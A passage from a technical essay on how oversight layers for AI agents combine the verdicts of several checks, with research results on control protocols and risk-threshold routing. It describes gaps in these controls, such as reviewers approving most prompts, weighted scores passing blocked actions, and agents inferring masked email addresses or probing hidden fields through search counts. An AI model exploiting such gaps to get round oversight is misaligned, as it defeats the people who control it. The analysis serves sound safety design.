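Each is a **compatible ranking** (in mathematics, a linear extension), a single scale that keeps every comparison in the partial order and ranks the unordered pairs by choice. The outcomes rule out the other 22 orders, but choosing between these two requires another basis, such as how much the company fears a leak compared with unsupervised sending.

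A declared order is justified as a tie-break. At an unmarked junction in much of Europe, drivers give way to the car on the right. The rule prevents collisions, but it doesn't mean the driver on the right has a more urgent journey. Similarly, a company can let escalate override modify whenever its checks disagree, but it still has no grounds for reporting that replacing human review with automatic removal loosened its policy.

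A declared order can also contradict a comparison that the outcomes settle. Strands Agents ranks confirm above guide, although guide cancels the tool call and confirm may end with the whole file being sent. If one check returns guide and another returns confirm, a person can approve an email that the first check alone would have stopped, so guide is stricter for the email itself. The designers may have good reasons for their order that concern later actions, since the agent might try again with nobody watching after guide, while confirm brings in a person straight away.

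### Who answers an escalation

Even a well-chosen scale cannot give escalate a fixed place, because what it lets happen depends on who answers. For the auditor's email, there are three main cases:

| Who answers | Possible outcomes | Unreviewed outcomes | Place in the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person who can approve or refuse | Order list, account numbers | Nothing | Between allow and block |
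| Nobody, and a timeout denies the request | Nothing | Nothing | Same as block |
| Software that approves every request | Order list, account numbers | Order list, account numbers | Same as allow |

In Claude Code, "ask" can lead to a prompt, a denial, or the call running without a prompt. Normally, the user sees a prompt. In a session that cannot show one, Claude Code denies the call unless a hook decides it. In auto mode, a classifier (a model that judges each action) replaces most prompts. If a hook in this mode returns "ask" for the tool that delivers a helper agent's report, the call runs without a prompt. The hook has to return "deny" to stop it.

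An escalation can be stricter than a block when nobody is there to answer it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that stops the agent and escalates to the user after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session. If the agent is running without a user interface, the system ends the whole run, whereas a block stops only one action.

Researchers face the same problem when they count results. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) studies a gate that returns allow, ask or deny. In live use, a request that nobody answers counts as denied after a fixed time. For the experiments, Jing counted an "ask" in two ways. The "self-approval" reading counts it as executed, assuming the agent approves its own request. The "strict" reading counts it as not executed automatically. The first reading groups escalate with allow, as a comparison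 of possible outcomes does, and the second groups it with block, as a comparison of unreviewed outcomes does.

Jing's main results use the self-approval reading. Of 117 attacks designed to evade the checks, 98.3% succeeded when the agent acted directly and 7.7% succeeded against the full system, which included an operating-system sandbox. The strict reading could lower the 7.7% figure but not raise it, because it counts fewer actions as executed.

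The choice matters more in a second experiment. Jing told three language models to require approval for dangerous actions and had each judge 150 cases five times. One model, gpt-6-astra, never refused. It answered "execute" in 67.3% of its calls and "ask" in the other 32.7%. All of its actions count as run under the self-approval reading, and about two-thirds do under the strict reading.

The effect is just as large for harmless tasks. Under the self-approval reading, 12.0% of claude-opus-5's calls on harmless tasks did not lead to execution, mostly because the model's answer was unreadable. It answered "ask" in another 28.0%, and counting those as not executed gives the strict figure of 40.0%. deepseek-v4.1-flash asked for confirmation in 62.7% of such calls, yet it held up none of the 30 harmless tasks when Jing took the majority answer for each task and counted "ask" as executed.

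Jing calls self-approval the conservative assumption. It is conservative for attacks, because every "ask" about a dangerous action counts as a failure, but generous for usefulness, because every "ask" about a harmless action counts as a success. The strict reading has the opposite bias, so a study should report results under both or measure what real reviewers do.

Anthropic reported in its article on how it built auto mode that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and in a later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), that they accept 97%. If reviewers approve nearly everything, escalating an action usually has the same result as allowing it, only later. The rate alone does not show that reviewers are careless, because most prompts probably concern safe commands, which a careful reviewer would also approve.

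A controlled study in the same announcement gives better evidence. The study replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the person approved it. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

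The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the study to support making auto mode the default. Still, the gap is large and suggests that an escalation late in a long session is close to an allow in practice. The outcome sets stay the same, but a scale that gives "ask" one fixed rank doesn't show how much the effect of asking changes between the first prompt and the fiftieth.

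How much a review restricts an agent may also depend on what the reviewer has to judge. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Some of that difference may reflect how often a plan misses what the user wanted, but it also fits with people looking harder at one large decision than at many small ones. If so, asking a person to approve one plan could restrict an agent more than asking them to approve fifty separate commands.

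## Combining verdicts when several checks disagree

For the auditor's email, the address check returns allow, the scanner returns modify, and the rule for outside email returns escalate. The oversight layer has to combine these three verdicts into one.

The usual rule is "most restrictive wins". In order theory, this means taking the **join** of the verdicts, which is the least restrictive intervention that is at least as restrictive as each of them. The join therefore takes every check's objection into account without adding any restriction beyond what the checks together require. On a single scale, the join is the strictest verdict that any check returned, but in a partial order it can be a verdict that no check returned.

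### Deny-overrides

This rule is much older than AI agents. XACML, a standard language for access-control policies, lets an organisation choose a "combining algorithm" to settle conflicts between rules. Under the deny-overrides algorithm, a single deny overrides any number of permits.

*The Logic of XACML* (Ramli, Nielson and Nielson, 2011) defines deny-overrides as a join over six values. These are permit, deny, not applicable, and three error values that record whether a failed rule could only have denied, could only have permitted, or could have done either.

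The join of two verdicts can be correct even when neither check returned that value. Suppose one hospital rule permits a nurse to read a record. A second rule denies access to restricted records, but it fails because the list of restricted records is offline. The join of "permit" and "failed, could only have denied" is "failed, could have done either". This describes the situation correctly because the answer depends on a list that nobody can consult.

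Whether a join is cautious depends on how the order is defined. Ramli and colleagues also define permit-overrides as a join, using an order in which permit ranks highest. *Tether* (2026), a policy engine for monitoring agents, orders policies by how much they permit, so its "join" allows an action if either policy allows it. The cautious combination, which requires both policies to allow the action, is its "meet".

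Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, explain when a system should follow the strictest verdict among its checks. Their example is a payment desk that can release, hold or block a transfer. Written rules check limits and blocked accounts, while a language model reads the stated purpose for signs of fraud. If the model fails to answer, that counts as "hold". Following the strictest verdict works well when a wrong hold does much less harm than a wrong release, the checks catch different problems, and a person follows up on whatever the system holds. It is unsuitable when the stricter outcome is itself dangerous, such as withholding an emergency call, and each new check brings its own false alarms.

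Handschuh and colleagues report test results from a hackathon project that paid invoices, but they did not rerun the tests. Of 300 synthetic invoices that should not have been paid, the model alone paid 178, the coded checks alone paid 89, and the two combined paid none. The combination also held 7 of 200 legitimate invoices, while the model alone held 2.

The perfect score probably overstates how well the system performs. In a blind test before the team added some later checks, the corresponding figures were 337, 174 and 29 out of 600. Even so, if the model and the coded checks had erred independently, about 98 invoices would have passed both. Only 29 did, which suggests that the two mostly failed on different invoices.

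### When modify meets escalate

Taking the strictest verdict is easy when every pair of verdicts can be ranked by restrictiveness, as in the system that Kachuee and colleagues describe. It is harder for the auditor's email, where some verdicts cannot be ranked against each other.

Modify and escalate are incomparable in the order derived earlier, so neither can be their join. Allow is too lenient, which leaves only block. The auditor therefore receives nothing, even though no check returned block and a trimmed email approved by a person could have satisfied both the scanner and the review rule.

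A single scale avoids the unnecessary block by dropping one of the two requirements. If escalate ranks above modify, the reviewer receives the full file and may release the account numbers. If modify ranks above escalate, the trimmed file goes out without review.

The outcome sets show what is missing. An intervention that satisfies both checks can let happen only what both of them let happen:

- Possible outcomes: {order list} ∩ {order list, account numbers} = {order list}
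- Unreviewed outcomes: {order list} ∩ {} = {}

Here ∩ means "what the two sets have in common". The order list may reach the auditor, but only after a person approves it. Block meets this condition but is stricter than necessary. Removing the account numbers and holding the rest for review would match it exactly. The join is block only because the four listed interventions do not include that combination.

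### Joining field by field

To fix this, each check records its verdict in three fields instead of a single word: whether the action may run, what the layer must remove, and what else must happen first.

| Check | May it run? | Remove | Required first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved address | Yes | Nothing | Nothing |
| Scanner | Yes | Account numbers | Nothing |
| Rule for outside email | Yes | Nothing | A person's approval |
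| Combined | Yes | Account numbers | A person's approval |

The layer then joins each field separately. A single "no" in the first field stops the action. In the other two, the layer collects everything that any check listed. For the auditor, the result is "hold the version without account numbers". Claude Code partly does this by having a separate field for rewrites.

Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, prove that this method gives a true join for a richer kind of policy. Their policies have seven fields, including the tools an agent may use, the data it may read, its budget, whether it needs human approval, and what evidence it must record. The combination of two policies allows only the tools and data that both permit, takes the smaller budget, requires approval if either policy does, and requires all the evidence that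 either requires.

Suppose one policy permits email and database tools with a $10 budget. Another permits email and calendar tools with a $4 budget and requires approval. Together they permit only email, with a $4 budget and required approval. No looser policy satisfies both, because adding a tool, raising the budget or removing the approval requirement would violate at least one of them.

This method sometimes still blocks every action. If one policy permits only email and the other permits only the calendar, the agent has no tool that both allow. These two policies conflict, unlike the scanner and the review rule.

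Tripathi and colleagues also separate errors in combining policies from errors in the facts that the policies receive, and their proof covers only the first kind. If the scanner misses the account numbers in an attachment, it lists nothing to remove, and joining the fields correctly will not protect the numbers.

Access-control systems already attach extra duties, called obligations, to their decisions. *A Rigorous Framework for Specification, Analysis and Enforcement of Access Control Policies* (2016) describes algorithms that return obligations together with a permit or deny, and how many they return depends on when evaluation stops. A "greedy" strategy, which XACML uses, saves time by stopping once the decision is certain. Under permit-overrides, the address check's permit would settle the decision for the auditor's email, and the system might stop before running the scanner, which would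 have added an obligation to remove the account numbers. A layer that joins fields therefore has to run every check, at least until one returns "no".

The layer must also handle obligations that the system fails to carry out. Under the framework's "deny-biased" setting, a permit takes effect only if the system carries out every obligation attached to it, so the email would not be sent if the system failed to remove the account numbers.

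### Constraints and obligations in AgentBound

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* applies this approach to agents in a framework called AgentBound. Three sources judge each action. The first is the authority that someone has delegated to the agent, such as a spending limit. The second is a set of rules signed by the agent's owner. The third is a description of what the action does on the target system, including whether anyone can reverse it. Each source returns a judgment with four parts:

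J = (verdict, constraints, obligations, provenance).

In AgentBound, each check produces a judgment with four parts: a verdict of permit, review or deny; constraints on how the action may run; obligations that must be met, such as human approval or the redaction of personal data; and a provenance record of which version of which policy produced the judgment. AgentBound combines these judgments by taking the strictest verdict, applying all the constraints together, and keeping every obligation and provenance record.

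In a sample record, an advertising agent wants to launch a campaign. The delegated authority returns "permit" and the owner's rules return "review." The final decision is "review," with an obligation to get human approval. If another source had added an obligation to redact customer names, the decision would have included both obligations. Human approval cannot widen the agent's authority, so a campaign that exceeds the spending limit is not allowed even if a reviewer approves it.

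The framework comes with a benchmark design but no results yet, so there is no evidence of how well it works in practice.

### Gate, request and response

Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), the system that Millstone and colleagues built, handles both the agent's request and the data that comes back. Its verdict is a plan with up to three parts:

- The **gate** is deny, defer or permit.
- The **shaped request** is what the layer will send, such as a narrower database query, a limit on the number of records, or fewer fields to write.
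- The **response shaping** determines which records and fields the agent receives and which text the layer masks.

A denied call has only a gate. A deferred call also has a shaped request, which waits for an outside decision. Only a permitted call has all three parts.

The data's owner sets the maximum that any agent may do, and each agent's separate policy can only narrow it. In one example, the owner lets agents list issues from a project tracker and see certain fields. One agent's policy adds a filter for its own team, a cap of 100 records and a shorter list of fields. The combined plan applies the filter, uses the smaller cap and returns only the fields that both policies include.

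OBPE can therefore represent "hold the version without account numbers" as a deferral with a shaped request.

Millstone and colleagues compare two plans by their gates first and, as their appendix explains, consider the other parts only when the gates match. Any deferred plan therefore counts as more restrictive than any permitted plan, however much the permitted plan removes. For example, holding the auditor's full file ranks as more restrictive than sending the trimmed file at once.

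This is correct for unreviewed outcomes but wrong for possible outcomes, because approving the deferred call could release the account numbers. The comparison leaves out that risk because the proof doesn't cover what happens after a call is deferred.

OBPE combines the verdicts' gates and requests separately, so it holds the trimmed file. If it instead used the gate-first ranking to pick the stricter of the two plans, it would hold the full file and drop the scanner's requirement. The ranking is harmless when the layer combines gates and requests separately, but it could mislead someone who used it to compare two policies.

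This order excludes text masking. If one mask leaves the first four digits of an account number visible and another leaves the last four, neither reveals less than the other. Applying one mask may also change the text so that the other no longer matches the number, so the result depends on the sequence. OBPE applies masks in a fixed sequence, lets full redaction override partial masks, and uses replacement text that cannot trigger a later mask. This makes the result repeatable, but an extra mask is not guaranteed to reveal less. Millstone and colleagues claim that a value is absent from a response only when OBPE removes the whole field or redacts the full value.

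The experiment tested OBPE on 71 tasks in simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work. It had 3,621 trials in total. In the main comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini received the same six rules for handling data, with or without OBPE. A trial failed if protected data reached the model, if an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or if a forbidden change reached the simulated product.

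OBPE cut the failure rate from 57.6% to 0.2%. When each group of similar tasks counted equally, the reduction was 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). Task completion fell from 79.1% to 60.9%, partly because OBPE stopped work that the policy forbade. The share of tasks completed safely rose from 22.0% to 58.9%, according to the main AI judge.

This is strong evidence that trimming requests and responses can protect data. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary work, because only 5 of the 71 tasks called for requests to pass unchanged. It provides almost no evidence about combining changes with human review, because only two tasks called for a deferral and the tested version never sends a deferred call, even after approval.

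The remaining failures also show that removing a value does not always keep it secret. In four of the 1,065 trials with full OBPE, the agent worked out a protected email address from a person's name and the company's usual address format. In another trial, the agent tested guesses about a hidden field by searching for them and seeing how many rows matched. A designer who lists only the fields a recipient gets may therefore underestimate what the recipient can learn.

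### When a change makes another verdict out of date

Joining fields assumes that all the checks judged the same action. Once the layer changes the action, some of those judgments may no longer apply.

*One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) studies this problem with a simulated agent that orders stock for a shop. Three gates check each order. The authority gate compares the order's value with a cap. The resource gate compares its predicted cost and carbon emissions with a budget. The evidence gate checks the data behind the order for problems such as an out-of-date price.

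Each gate returns one of five responses, which are, from least to most restrictive, admit, substitute, degrade, escalate and block. Substitute, for instance, replaces a faulty value with a trusted one. When gates disagree, the most restrictive response applies. Besanson presents this ranking as an operating policy for one system and accepts that other systems could use a partial order. The safety argument relies only on the distinction between the first three responses, after which an order runs, and escalate and block, after which it does not run automatically.

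That caution is sensible, because a "substitute" verdict is not always stricter than an "admit" verdict. For example, correcting a price that was too low makes the order more expensive than the one the agent proposed.

As long as no gate changes the order, taking the strictest response gives the same result whichever gate runs first, even if a gate runs twice, and adding a gate never makes the result looser. Besanson confirmed this by computer for every sequence of up to four responses.

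Substitution breaks this pattern. The authority gate admits one simulated order because its value at a faulty price is 31.06, below the gate's cap of 35.54. The evidence gate then corrects the price, which raises the value to 40.02. If the layer runs each gate only once, on the original order, it lets through an order that exceeds the cap. It could also hold an order that the corrected price would have brought under the cap.

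Besanson's rule is to make the change, recalculate everything that depends on it, and rerun all the checks on the new version. Only the new verdicts go into the join. In one run with 10,164 decisions, checking only once let through 239 orders that broke a limit. With repeated checks, no executed order broke a limit in any of 30 runs. The guarantee assumes that the gates behave predictably, that repeating a correction changes nothing further, and that nothing else changes between the last check and the action.

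The same problem can arise when a change only removes something. Suppose a fourth check lets a spreadsheet leave the company only if it matches a version signed by the finance team. The auditor's original file matches but the trimmed file does not, so the trimmed email fails a check that the full email passed, even though it is more restrictive. For the same reason, the layer should finish its changes and automatic checks before it shows the email to a reviewer.

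### When the sequence of changes matters

If two gates can change an action, the result may depend on which runs first. In Besanson's second workflow, the evidence gate can correct a price and the resource gate can cut the quantity to fit the budget.

Suppose the agent orders 10 items at a recorded price of 5 each. The correct price is 10, and the cost budget is 60.

- **Price first:** the order would cost 100, so the resource gate cuts it to 5 items, the most that the cost and carbon budgets allow. The final cost is 50.
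- **Quantity first:** the order appears to cost 50, so the resource gate leaves it at 10 items. Correcting the price then raises the cost to 100, which is over budget.

Besanson tried three values for each of five inputs, which gives 3⁵ = 243 cases. The two sequences gave different results in 86 of them. They also differed in 150 of a further 200 randomly chosen cases.

Running all the checks again would catch the order that costs 100, but the two sequences would still not be equivalent, because one produces an acceptable order for 5 items and the other produces an order that the layer must stop or change again. Besanson therefore treats the sequence as part of the policy, which designers should write down and auditors should be able to inspect.

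The order of simple deletions does not matter. Removing account numbers and then phone numbers leaves the same file as removing them in the reverse order, so the layer can collect deletions in one field. Limits can give different results depending on when they are applied. Keeping the first 100 rows and then deleting closed accounts may leave 80 rows, while deleting the closed accounts first may leave 100. OBPE avoids this ambiguity by running its stages in a fixed order.

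A correction can also introduce a new error. Besanson's evidence gate takes replacement values from data it admitted earlier and stored. If it fails to detect a wrong value, it may save that value and use it to "correct" later orders. This happened 14.7 times per run on average in the daily workflow. Requiring three consistent readings before accepting a value reduced the average to 0.2. Combining the gates did not help detect the bad values, because no way of joining verdicts can reveal an error that none of the gates can detect.

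These simulations show that the failures can happen, but not how often they happen in real systems. They used no AI model. The purchases came from real retail data, but Besanson added artificial records about data quality and chose the error rates. In the scenario that produced the 239 bad orders, Besanson deliberately set the cap between the faulty and corrected values. The 86 cases concern two particular kinds of change on a chosen grid, so they do not show that a third of all pairs of changes would conflict. The simulations also do not cover cases where several agents draw on the same budget at once.

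### Why adding up scores can lose an objection

Some designers might prefer a weighted score to a join. In Besanson's version, admit scores 1 point, substitute 0.75, degrade 0.5, escalate 0.25, and block 0. The layer multiplies each gate's points by a weight, adds the results, and runs the action if the total reaches a threshold.

The problem with weighted scoring is that two admits can outweigh a block. If three gates have equal weights that add up to 1, two admits and a block give a score of about 0.67. This exceeds a threshold of 0.5, so the action runs despite the block.

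Besanson derives the exact condition. Let *W* be the sum of the weights, *w* the smallest weight and *τ* the threshold. Some blocked action can get through exactly when

τ ≤ W − w.

The right-hand side is the highest score possible with a block, which occurs when the gate with the smallest weight returns block and all the others return admit. The condition covers only block verdicts, because an escalate verdict still adds some points, so an action that receives one can pass a threshold high enough to stop any action that receives a block.

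Three gates with five responses each give 5³ = 125 combinations. In 27 of them, every gate lets the action run. In the other 98, at least one gate escalates or blocks, and the join always holds the action. Besanson tested a weighted score with 264 settings of its weights and threshold, and the worst setting let the action run in 48 of those 98 combinations.

One setting that gives this result puts all the weight on one of the three gates, which few designers would do. Equal weights are hardly better, since with a threshold of 0.5 Besanson's points let 45 of the 98 combinations run. Raising the threshold to just above 0.75 stops all 45 but also holds 17 of the 27 combinations to which no gate objects. These figures count each combination once, so they are not estimates of how often a real system would make either mistake.

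Besanson still accepts weighted scores to help a system choose among several actions once each has passed every gate.

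## Choosing an intervention from a risk score

A score can also choose the intervention directly. In threshold routing, the oversight layer estimates how likely an action is to fail or cause harm, and higher estimates trigger stricter interventions. *CARE* (2026), a checker for shell commands, adds up several kinds of evidence and uses two thresholds:

- allow if score < τ_low
- warn if τ_low ≤ score < τ_high
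- deny if score ≥ τ_high

The score in *CARE* is a weighted sum, so a value of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance of harm. Other systems have more intervention steps. For risky conversations, *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) recommends a warning, then extra confirmations, then a more cautious model, and finally ending the session. Thresholds are popular partly because they are easy to adjust, and some systems, such as Safety Sentry, leave the adjustment to the operator.

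*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) combines a risk score with fixed rules. If a plan breaks exactly one critical rule, the monitor blocks it if the score is 0.75 or higher and otherwise asks the user to confirm it. If a plan breaks no rule, the monitor still asks for confirmation if the score is 0.70 or higher. The monitor can also send a plan back to the agent for revision.

On 128 synthetic plans, the monitor detected unsafe plans very well (F1 of 0.949, where 1 is perfect), but its choice of intervention matched the answer key only 64% of the time. The rules alone detected unsafe plans equally well and matched the answer key 37% of the time. The risk score therefore helped the monitor choose an intervention, though this was still much harder than detecting unsafe plans.

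### What thresholds assume

Threshold routing assumes that the best intervention moves up a single scale as risk rises. Suppose two emails both score 0.8. The first is the email to the auditor, which the layer can fix by removing the account numbers. The second is addressed to an impostor whose address resembles the auditor's, and no edit to the file makes it safe to send. The best choice is to modify the first email and block the second, but thresholds on this score assign both the same intervention.

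Coding agents have the same problem. Shi and Assunção (2026) point out in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* that a run can fail because the task is hard, because the model is weak, or because one attempt went badly. A hard task calls for stopping or asking a person, a weak model calls for switching to a stronger one, and a bad attempt calls for trying again.

The predictors read part of an agent's run and estimated whether it would fail. They rated a failed run as riskier than a successful one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A score based only on how many other models had failed the same task did so 92% of the time. A predictor can therefore look accurate just by identifying hard tasks, where a retry is least likely to help.

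### Trying every option from the same state

*Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters. Its controller can let an agent continue, hand the task to an expert, or quit. Continuing corresponds to allow, and quitting ends the whole run. A handoff differs from escalate because the expert is other software that takes over the task.

Let Q_a(h) be the expected utility of option *a* after the history *h*, including costs. The advantage of an intervention *i* over continuing is

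τᵢ(h) = Qᵢ(h) − Q_continue(h).

The probability of failure describes only what happens if the agent continues, so it is not enough to calculate the difference in utility between continuing and handing off. When quitting is also possible, the controller has to compare all three utilities, because a handoff can be better than continuing but worse than quitting.

Ordinary logs record only what happened after the option that was taken. To test the other options, Zhang and colleagues replayed an agent to a chosen point in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, checked that every step matched the original run, and then tried each option from there. The controller learns from these results during training, so in use it chooses one option without trying any of them first. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark, describes a similar method for options closer to those of an oversight layer,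 such as requesting approval, restricting an action's scope, or blocking it.

The main test covered 26 runs and used a planner built into ALFWorld as the expert. Regret is the average utility lost compared with the option that turned out best.

| Basis for the decision | Regret |
|---|---|
| Failure score with two thresholds | 0.506 |
| Failure score, with thresholds and the order of options chosen using the test results | 0.275 |
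| One number trained on intervention outcomes | 0.229 |
| Features of the episode so far | 0.110 |

The features include the step number, the type of action and the agent's stated confidence. Using them instead of the usual thresholds cut regret by 0.396 (95% confidence interval 0.310 to 0.488). Even thresholds chosen using the correct answers did worse than a single score trained on the effects of interventions.

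These controllers differ in several ways, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a comparison that changed only what the model learned to predict. Regret was 0.513 when the model predicted failure and 0.094 when it predicted the utility of a handoff. Most of the regret therefore came from predicting failure instead of utility, and much less came from using a single number.

This result depends on a capable expert. When the expert stopped after two or three steps, the single-number scores trained on handoffs did worse on average than the failure score. Only a controller that predicted the value of both continuing and handing off did better than the failure score, though each of these tests had just six runs.

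### Two states with the same risk

Suppose an agent has an 82% chance of failing in each of two states. In state A it is searching in the wrong room, and an expert could probably finish the task. In state B it has made a mistake that may be impossible to undo.

Zhang and colleagues score success as +1 and failure as −1 in ALFWorld, and they subtract 0.05 for a handoff and 0.01 for each step. Quitting is worth 0. This example assumes that ten steps remain under either of the other options and that the expert succeeds 90% of the time in A and 30% in B.

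| Option | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.18 − 0.82 − 0.10 = −0.74 | −0.74 |
| Hand off | 0.90 − 0.10 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.65 | 0.30 − 0.70 − 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.55 |
| Quit | 0 | 0 |

The best option is to hand off in A and to quit in B. In B, handing off is 0.19 better than continuing but still loses more than quitting.

If the two states are equally common, the best rule based only on risk is to hand off in both, which gives an average of 0.05. Choosing an intervention for each state separately gives an average of 0.325. A more accurate risk estimate would not close this gap, because the estimate of 82% is already correct in both states.

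### Why recalibration cannot help

This mixing was common in the ALFWorld data. Among states with a failure score above 0.7, handing off was best in 46% and quitting in 48%. The two groups' scores were interleaved, so no cutoff separated them.

Designers often respond to a poor score by recalibrating it, so that about 80% of the cases scored 0.8 really do fail. But if *T* is a strictly increasing recalibration, then

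T(score) > T(t) exactly when score > t.

Any threshold on the new score selects the same states as some threshold on the old one. The scores of states A and B change, but they remain equal to each other.

Zhang and colleagues confirmed this with the agent's own confidence. A standard recalibration method cut the confidence's calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318. Another method, which can give different scores the same value, raised the failure score's regret from 0.358 to 0.462.

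Calibration is still useful when a designer fixes a threshold in advance or multiplies a probability by the harm a failure would cause, but it doesn't measure what an intervention would achieve.

### Results with a real handoff

The online test used 300 new ALFWorld tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the model that took over.

| Policy | Handed off | Quit | Succeeded | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
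| Always hand off | 100% | 0% | 40% | −0.391 |
| Failure-score thresholds | 48% | 27% | 37% | −0.146 |
| Features of the episode | 35% | 28% | 45% | 0.020 |
| Quit after the first step | 0% | 100% | 0% | −0.010 |

The controller that used features succeeded more often than the threshold rule with fewer handoffs, and its utility was higher in all six runs. But it only just beat quitting immediately, because a failure lowers utility as much as a success raises it. The test also doesn't show how much of the gain came from better handoffs and how much from better choices about when to stop.

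Regret fell less on other benchmarks. The reduction was 0.076 on ScienceWorld, which simulates science experiments, and 0.029 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It was 0.019 on HotpotQA, where questions require combining several documents, and the confidence interval there included zero. On GSM8K and HotpotQA, the intervention was to have the same model work out its answer again. If a second attempt rarely helps, choosing when to make one cannot help much either.

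### Matching the intervention to the type of harm

An alternative is to use the risk score only to decide whether an action runs, and to choose the response in another way. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate phone apps.

One model scores each proposed tap or keystroke, and the action runs if its score is at or below a threshold. Feng and colleagues set the threshold using *n* labelled actions and a harm budget α. They choose the highest threshold for which

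(harmful actions that would run + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 999 labelled actions and a risk limit of 1%, the threshold may let through at most nine harmful ones. If future actions resemble the labelled ones, the expected share of all future actions that are harmful and still run is at most 1%.

A second model chooses what to do with each action that the threshold stops. The answer key used for scoring assigns one response to each type of harm:

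| Type of harm | Expected response |
|---|---|
| Misuse: the user asks for something harmful | Abort |
| Injection: text on the screen tries to redirect the agent | Ask the user to confirm |
| Misbehaviour: the agent makes a mistake on a harmless task | Reflect, so that the agent reconsiders |

Feng and colleagues score these responses as unranked categories. Choosing "reflect" when the correct response is "abort" counts as a wrong answer, with no extra penalty for being too lenient. CORA scored 85.3% on this measure, and the best comparison system scored 57.1%.

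Categories avoid forcing the responses onto one scale, but the answer key was not based on testing which response worked. It also conflicts with some of the successes Feng and colleagues describe. In one, an agent is about to press a one-tap purchase button by mistake, and CORA asks the user to confirm. That is sensible for a purchase, but the correct answer in the key is "reflect" because the error counts as misbehaviour. In another, CORA closes a malicious pop-up and carries on with the task, although the correct answer in the key is to ask for confirmation. The type of harm, like the level of risk, can therefore be too coarse a guide.

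### When accurate warnings make agents worse

Interventions also have side effects. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a critic that ranked failing steps above successful ones about 94% of the time. When the critic estimated the probability of failure at above 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On one set of questions, undoing actions cut an agent's success rate from 64% to 38%.

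The explanation is that interventions can rescue bad runs but also ruin good ones. Let *p* be the share of runs that would fail without intervention, *r* the share of those that it rescues, and *d* the share of successful runs that it ruins. The success rate changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × d,

which is positive only when p > d / (r + d). In an ALFWorld pilot, *r* was about 12% and *d* about 56%, so intervention would pay only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, and the best intervention in the full test raised success by 2.8 percentage points.

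Skill at diagnosing failures does not guarantee good live oversight. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) let models replace one action in a failed run. Because an agent may succeed on a second try by luck, they subtracted the success rate of a placebo replay, which repeated the agent's original action. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at repairing runs it knew had failed, but the weakest of five supervisors when it had to watch runs unfold.

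Training on the outcomes of interventions doesn't remove the problem. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) started from 1,036 saved points in a simulated environment and tried the available options, which were to ask the user, look something up, make a reversible change, or make an irreversible one. They trained a controller on the results, and it then overrode the agent's choices.

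With no limit on overrides, the controller intervened at 93% of decision points and lowered the benchmark's overall score by 0.071. Liu and colleagues then added a rule that permanently returned control to the agent after the controller proposed the same kind of action three times in a row. The intervention rate fell to 23%, and the score was 0.034 higher than the unmodified agent's.

A likely reason is that the training data recorded the effect of one override followed by the agent's normal behaviour. Repeated overrides lead to situations the data did not cover.

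The improvement is uncertain because the confidence interval included zero when Liu and colleagues allowed for differences between families of tasks. A rule that made one fixed choice about as often was not clearly worse, so the benefit may come mostly from intervening less. The training data was also unstable, since repeating the trials changed the best option at 345 of 725 points. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their ALFWorld trials five times, the best option changed at only 3 of 72 points.

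### When thresholds are enough

Thresholds work well when there are only two options and one is clearly stricter, as in CORA's decision to run or stop an action. Lowering CORA's threshold can only stop more actions, so the threshold controls strictness.

They can also work with several nested interventions, if each has about the same effect in every state. Suppose intervention *i* keeps a share bᵢ of the benefit *B* when an action is safe, and a share hᵢ of the harm *H* when it is dangerous. At risk *p*, its expected value is

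(1 − p) × bᵢ × B − p × hᵢ × H.

If a stricter intervention keeps less of both, its value relative to a looser one rises steadily with *p*. The best choice therefore becomes stricter as risk grows, which is the assumption behind threshold routing.

For example, suppose a robot's work has a value of 1 and an injury has a value of −10. Slowing down leaves 70% of the work and 20% of the harm, and stopping leaves neither. The robot should then continue when the risk is below about 4%, slow down between 4% and 26%, and stop above 26%. The argument fails if slowing down prevents most injuries in one state and none in another.

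A threshold on failure risk is also enough if the intervention always works. In a version of the GSM8K test where checking always gives the right answer, checking is worth 0.9 and continuing is worth 1 − 1.5*p*, so the best rule is to check whenever *p* exceeds 1/15.

In other cases, the score should predict what the intervention would achieve. The data for this is harder to get, because ordinary logs record failures but not the results of untried options. Designers need to use replays or, if a system cannot be replayed, randomised tests. In ALFWorld, recording a second option roughly doubled the collection time. In a separate test with four options, however, Zhang and colleagues kept 92% of the gain with a quarter of the extra trials.

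Public services face the same trade-off when they decide whom to help. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) found that people at higher risk benefit more on average in most areas, but that risk leaves much of the variation in benefit unexplained. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that there can be moral reasons to help those at highest risk first, even if others would gain more. So risk is a reasonable starting point when nobody has measured the benefits.

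### The best action may not be the strictest

Choosing the best action is a different task from ranking actions by strictness, because the best action depends on how much each result is worth.

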